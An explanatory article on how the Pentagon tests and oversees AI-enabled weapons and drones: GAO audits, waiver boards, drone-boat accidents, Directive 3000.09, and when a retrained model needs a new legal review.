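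GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some oversaw weapons outside their expertise, and the gaps included electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense. Expertise in that field matters because jamming decides many drone fights. Officers also lost access to central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

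Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officers who lost colleagues to the cuts and have an interest in their office's size. GAO's public summary doesn't name a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. Such a case would take time to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it.

Fast programs get the least oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition lets a program skip many of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E's officers told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, in which testers shoot real munitions at or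 from a weapon.

DOT&E's leadership has accepted the push for speed. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that testers must greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational tests. The office would collect useful data from all of them, and from early versions that soldiers already have. Quade also asked for large investments in test ranges, which can't yet imitate AI-enabled enemy systems well enough to show whether American weapons would withstand them.

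Combining the tests would save months, and it suits AI because models change so often. It also makes the independent office rely more on data from the company selling the weapon. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing some test conditions late and in secret, then checking whether the company's earlier results predicted the outcome, but this requires staff.

GAO had made a similar case for earlier testing in December 2025. It wanted testers to help write a program's acquisition strategy and to test in short rounds, partly on digital copies of the weapon. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had not acted on any of them by August 2026. The recommendations offered a way to go faster without cutting independent testing, so the lack of action is harder to explain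 than the staff cuts.

The public now sees less of the test results. By 31 July 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, the lawmakers wrote. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain their removal.

### Ten AI projects

In a second audit, dated 14 October 2026, GAO examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" principles, which it adopted to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department had 378 AI projects by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO questioned officials from ten of them, including projects on automatic target recognition.

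Six of the ten project teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage.

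Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, but their answers about monitoring matter to the argument about speed. Real use often finds faults that tests miss, as advocates of speed say and Ukraine's experience with jamming shows, but somebody has to record those faults. A project that skips tests and then doesn't monitor its system has neither way of finding them.

The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. The division's council, in which Pentagon offices share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete. Officials said they were unlikely to hire more people during a reorganization.

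In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law. His definition leaves out testing, which used to be central.

### The board that can waive the rules

In the same speech, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that the department would treat as operational risks, Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The "SWAT team" is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute or take the matter to the Deputy Secretary.

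The board can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires of major weapons. But it could waive many of the rules on testing AI, because they are in department manuals, not statutes. One of those rules requires testers to hide a data set from developers and try to poison the model. Cheap drones and software also tend to fall outside the statutes, which Congress wrote with large programs in mind.

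The board's place in the Pentagon is also a problem, because the same under secretary is responsible for both the projects' progress and the waivers that would speed them up. The board belongs to the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which since August 2025 has also supervised CDAO, the office that runs Swarm Forge.

Law professor Jessica Tillipman noted that the memorandum gives the board this power without mentioning compensating controls (WashingtonExec, 2026). A compensating control is a substitute for the waived rule. If the board waived cold-weather tests for a drone, for example, it could forbid units to fly the drone below freezing until someone ran the tests. It could also set the waiver to expire after 90 days.

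No list of the board's waivers is public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has waived important tests or only routine paperwork. The Pentagon could publish the number of waivers, the rules they set aside and their expiry dates without revealing anything about a weapon.

Congress has sought both common testing standards and faster adoption of military AI. The 2026 defense law creates a team that must set department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in that law, many of which aim to speed up adoption. An earlier draft would also have rolled back some testing requirements, according to an analysis quoted in Techdirt's *The Department Of Defense Wants Less Proof Its Software Works*. For the 2027 law, the House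 Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central list of ranges; more ranges would shorten the wait for tests without weakening them.

Hegseth used a narrower version of the same approach for counter-drone defenses. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, he told officials to accept other offices' test results and to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026) reported a revised version in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

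Much of this is sensible. Five services don't each need to test the same radar, and the memorandum counts a delivery as a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely. But it requires a signed explanation for a refusal, so an official with a doubtful case will find it easier to approve. Approving offices could correct that by recording the evidence behind each interim approval and what remains untested.

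### Accidents in fast programs

The best-documented accidents involved the Navy's drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a boat built by BlackSea Technologies had stalled during a test off California the month before, and that a boat built by Saronic had then hit its side and vaulted over the deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. DIU, the Pentagon office that had acquired the technology, paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

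In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had stopped accepting commands during a Navy exercise, and that a test of the company's drone interceptor in Oregon had started a fire that burned 22 acres. Anduril, one of the companies later chosen for the June Crucible, replied that it tests hard and early and expects things to fail.

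That reply is partly right. All of these failures happened in tests, where they should happen, and nobody died. When jammers defeated the two drones in Alaska in June 2025, the buyer also learned something useful. A developer that reports no failures has probably tested too gently.

The reply is weaker when a test endangers people, because engineers did not plan for accidents like a captain ending up in the water. Fast programs need their strictest rules to protect the people around the machine, such as a minimum distance and a separate switch that cuts the engine even if the software has crashed. These rules add little time to testing.

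None of these reports gives the number of hours the boats ran, so they can't show whether fast programs have more accidents than slow ones. Two accidents would be alarming in 50 hours but might be normal in 5,000 for a new type of vessel. The Navy has the running hours and could publish an accident rate.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It was first issued in 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

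All weapons with autonomous functions must pass realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, that it stays within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or asks for instructions if it can't. Designers must also leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

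Few of the contests would meet that standard on their own. The January swarm demonstration had no opponent, and the Gauntlets' main strike missions used stationary targets. Contest data can help show that a drone flies and hits its target, but the directive also requires evidence that it works against an opponent trying to defeat it.

Some weapons need approval from senior officials as well, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first decision and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Whether a weapon needs this review depends mainly on who selects the target:

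| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | The operator, on the screen | No |
| Base defense that intercepts incoming drones | Software, while an operator watches and can stop it | Usually no |
| Swarm that searches an area and attacks the vehicles it finds | Software | Yes |

The disagreement about the January demonstration therefore matters legally. If a person designated the tanks, as Auterion said, the swarm is in the same category as drones that use terminal guidance. If the lead drone chose them, as the Pentagon's narrator suggested, a fielded version could need the senior review.

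A Pentagon official said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, Breaking Defense reported. The Deputy Secretary may waive it when there is an urgent military need. A bill recorded by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, would require the Secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration. The bill would cover waivers under this directive but not the Barrier Removal Board's other decisions.

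According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026 in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days and required annual reviews afterward. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had published no new text. Until it does, companies preparing for the next Crucible don't know which rules their swarms will have to meet.

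Supporters and critics of the rewrite disagree about what is out of date. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon. Battle-planning tools like those in the Air Force's DASH experiments could then need similar tests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing policy, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

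Senator Ruben Gallego is more worried about lost safeguards. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in an allied country so that the ally expels American forces, a danger that most of the debate overlooks. He presents no evidence that anyone has planned this. A red team could test whether it is possible by trying to make a system attack a chosen friendly vehicle, which is harder and more useful than making it miss.

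### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires lawyers to review new weapons. The treaty doesn't specify how to conduct a review, and states rarely publish their reviews.

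Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They then ask whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. That last answer hardly changes from year to year for a rifle, but for a drone that recognizes its own targets, it depends on the software's error rates and on where the drone flies.

Suppose a drone attacks 90 percent of the military trucks it sees and 5 percent of the civilian ones. In an area with 10 military and 90 civilian trucks, it would attack nine military trucks and four or five civilian ones, so about a third of the trucks it attacked would be civilian. On a front line with 95 military and five civilian trucks, it would attack about 86 military trucks and usually no civilian ones. The same drone might therefore be lawful on the front line but indiscriminate in the first area.

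An update can improve a drone's test score while making it more likely to hit civilian trucks. If retraining raises its hit rate to 95 percent for military trucks and 8 percent for civilian trucks, the drone will score higher in any contest that uses only military vehicles. In the mixed area, 43 percent of the trucks it hits would now be civilian.

The directive partly addresses this problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires new testing after changes to how a system operates, including those caused by machine learning, to show that the system has kept its safety features. For counter-drone weapons, the September memorandum forbids repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.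 Neither rule makes clear whether routine retraining counts as such a change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon again if a modification alters its function. Applied to drones, that principle could work like this:

| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Different radio frequency | Range and jamming | No |
| Confidence threshold moved within declared limits | None, if testers tried both limits | No |
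| Model retrained on the same targets | Misses and false alarms on hidden data | Only if error rates exceed those the lawyers relied on |
| New region or season | Local images, then flights | If civilian objects look different or are more common |
| New target category | Full | Yes |
| Operator no longer confirms each target | Full, with the senior review | Yes |

The lawyers would have to write the highest acceptable error rate into the first review, so that engineers could check each update against it in an afternoon. Most updates would then need no lawyer. The ten days the counter-drone memorandum allows for a legal review would be enough for the rest, if the lawyers received the test data with the request.

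Systems that learn in the field are harder to test, because nobody has time to compare versions between sorties. Testers can certify a fixed system against known conditions, but the certificate for one that keeps learning may lose its value as soon as conditions change, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. The enemy can also feed the system misleading examples. Swarm Forge aims to develop drones that adjust their target categories during a mission, which is the kind of change that most needs a review.

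The simplest solution is to let drones learn freely about navigation and jamming but lock the list of target categories before takeoff. If commanders need to add categories during a mission, testers would have to examine how the drone learns them, for example by showing it 50 decoys and counting how many it classifies as a new kind of tank.

Since September 2026, Pentagon software policy has required a person to approve any AI-written change to safety-critical code, and teams to record the models, versions and main data sets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Keeping the same record for each drone would let investigators find out which version was flying when something went wrong.

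### Contests that help the enemy, and races to the bottom

An enemy can learn from a public contest what to prepare for. The Gauntlet rankings showed that a drone controlled over fiber-optic cable had won the first round, but Russia had been using such drones since 2024 and learned little from the result. Publishing a swarm tactic would help an enemy more, especially if the tactic depended on surprise. No enemy is publicly known to have exploited contest results, so this risk remains theoretical. The harm from secrecy is easier to see, because buyers and lawmakers can't correct faults they never hear about. Organizers can publish how many systems failed without revealing how an enemy could cause those failures.

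The fear of a race to the bottom also rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence. If two rivals each believe that fielding untested AI first would give them an advantage, both may cut testing and end up with more accidents and the same balance of power. American officials do talk this way, and Hegseth has changed rules on that basis. Evidence that China has relaxed its testing in response is lacking, partly because little is public about Chinese test rules.

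Dropping a test to field a weapon sooner only helps if the weapon works. An army gains nothing by being first with a drone that loses its way after 90 seconds of jamming. Armies are most tempted to skip checks that protect civilians or allies, because skipping those doesn't make the weapon less deadly to the enemy. Agreements between rivals would therefore do the most good if they covered those checks. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding.

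Contest scoring can also reduce human control. The first Gauntlet scored speed, which gave companies a reason to remove the operator's confirmation step. No organizer has published a comparison that would show whether teams have done this, though organizers could easily make one by counting how often operators confirmed a target in each round.

Jamming is a better-documented reason for handing over the decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten drones chose their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area, said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker who disclosed the attack. He sells drones, so his claim is partly advertising.

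On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found that it carried an Nvidia computer and apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had flown without human guidance. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that a later investigation found that people had directed the drone toward the gas station and that its software had then picked out what were probably propane tanks. If so, people made the decision that killed the civilians, and the case is weak evidence that AI misidentifies targets. It still shows that a cheap weapon can finish an attack when nobody can call it back.

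People make such errors too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger's case for human judgment, opens with a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. A fair test would send trained crews and the software over the same course, with the same civilian vehicles, and count the wrong targets for each.

Systems that work on their own can also fail when used together. The boats off California came from two companies, and in early rounds of Project Flytrap, many sensors sending data at once overloaded the network. A base with ten systems has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, as when a jammer cuts the link to a friendly interceptor. If each system changes its software eight times a year and every change affects its nine neighbors, engineers would have to make 720 pair checks a year. Accepting another base's test results doesn't help, because the systems there had different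 neighbors.

The most serious accidents would involve two enemies' systems reacting to each other. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that opaque AI raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. For example, a defensive swarm might mistake a patrol's sudden turn for an attack and launch, and the other side's swarm might respond before either commander had looked at a screen. No publicly known clash has happened this way. Neither side can test for it because neither has the other's software, but each could require a human decision before its system fires first in response to an unexpected move. In September 2026, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents, which would give commanders a way to say that a launch was a mistake.
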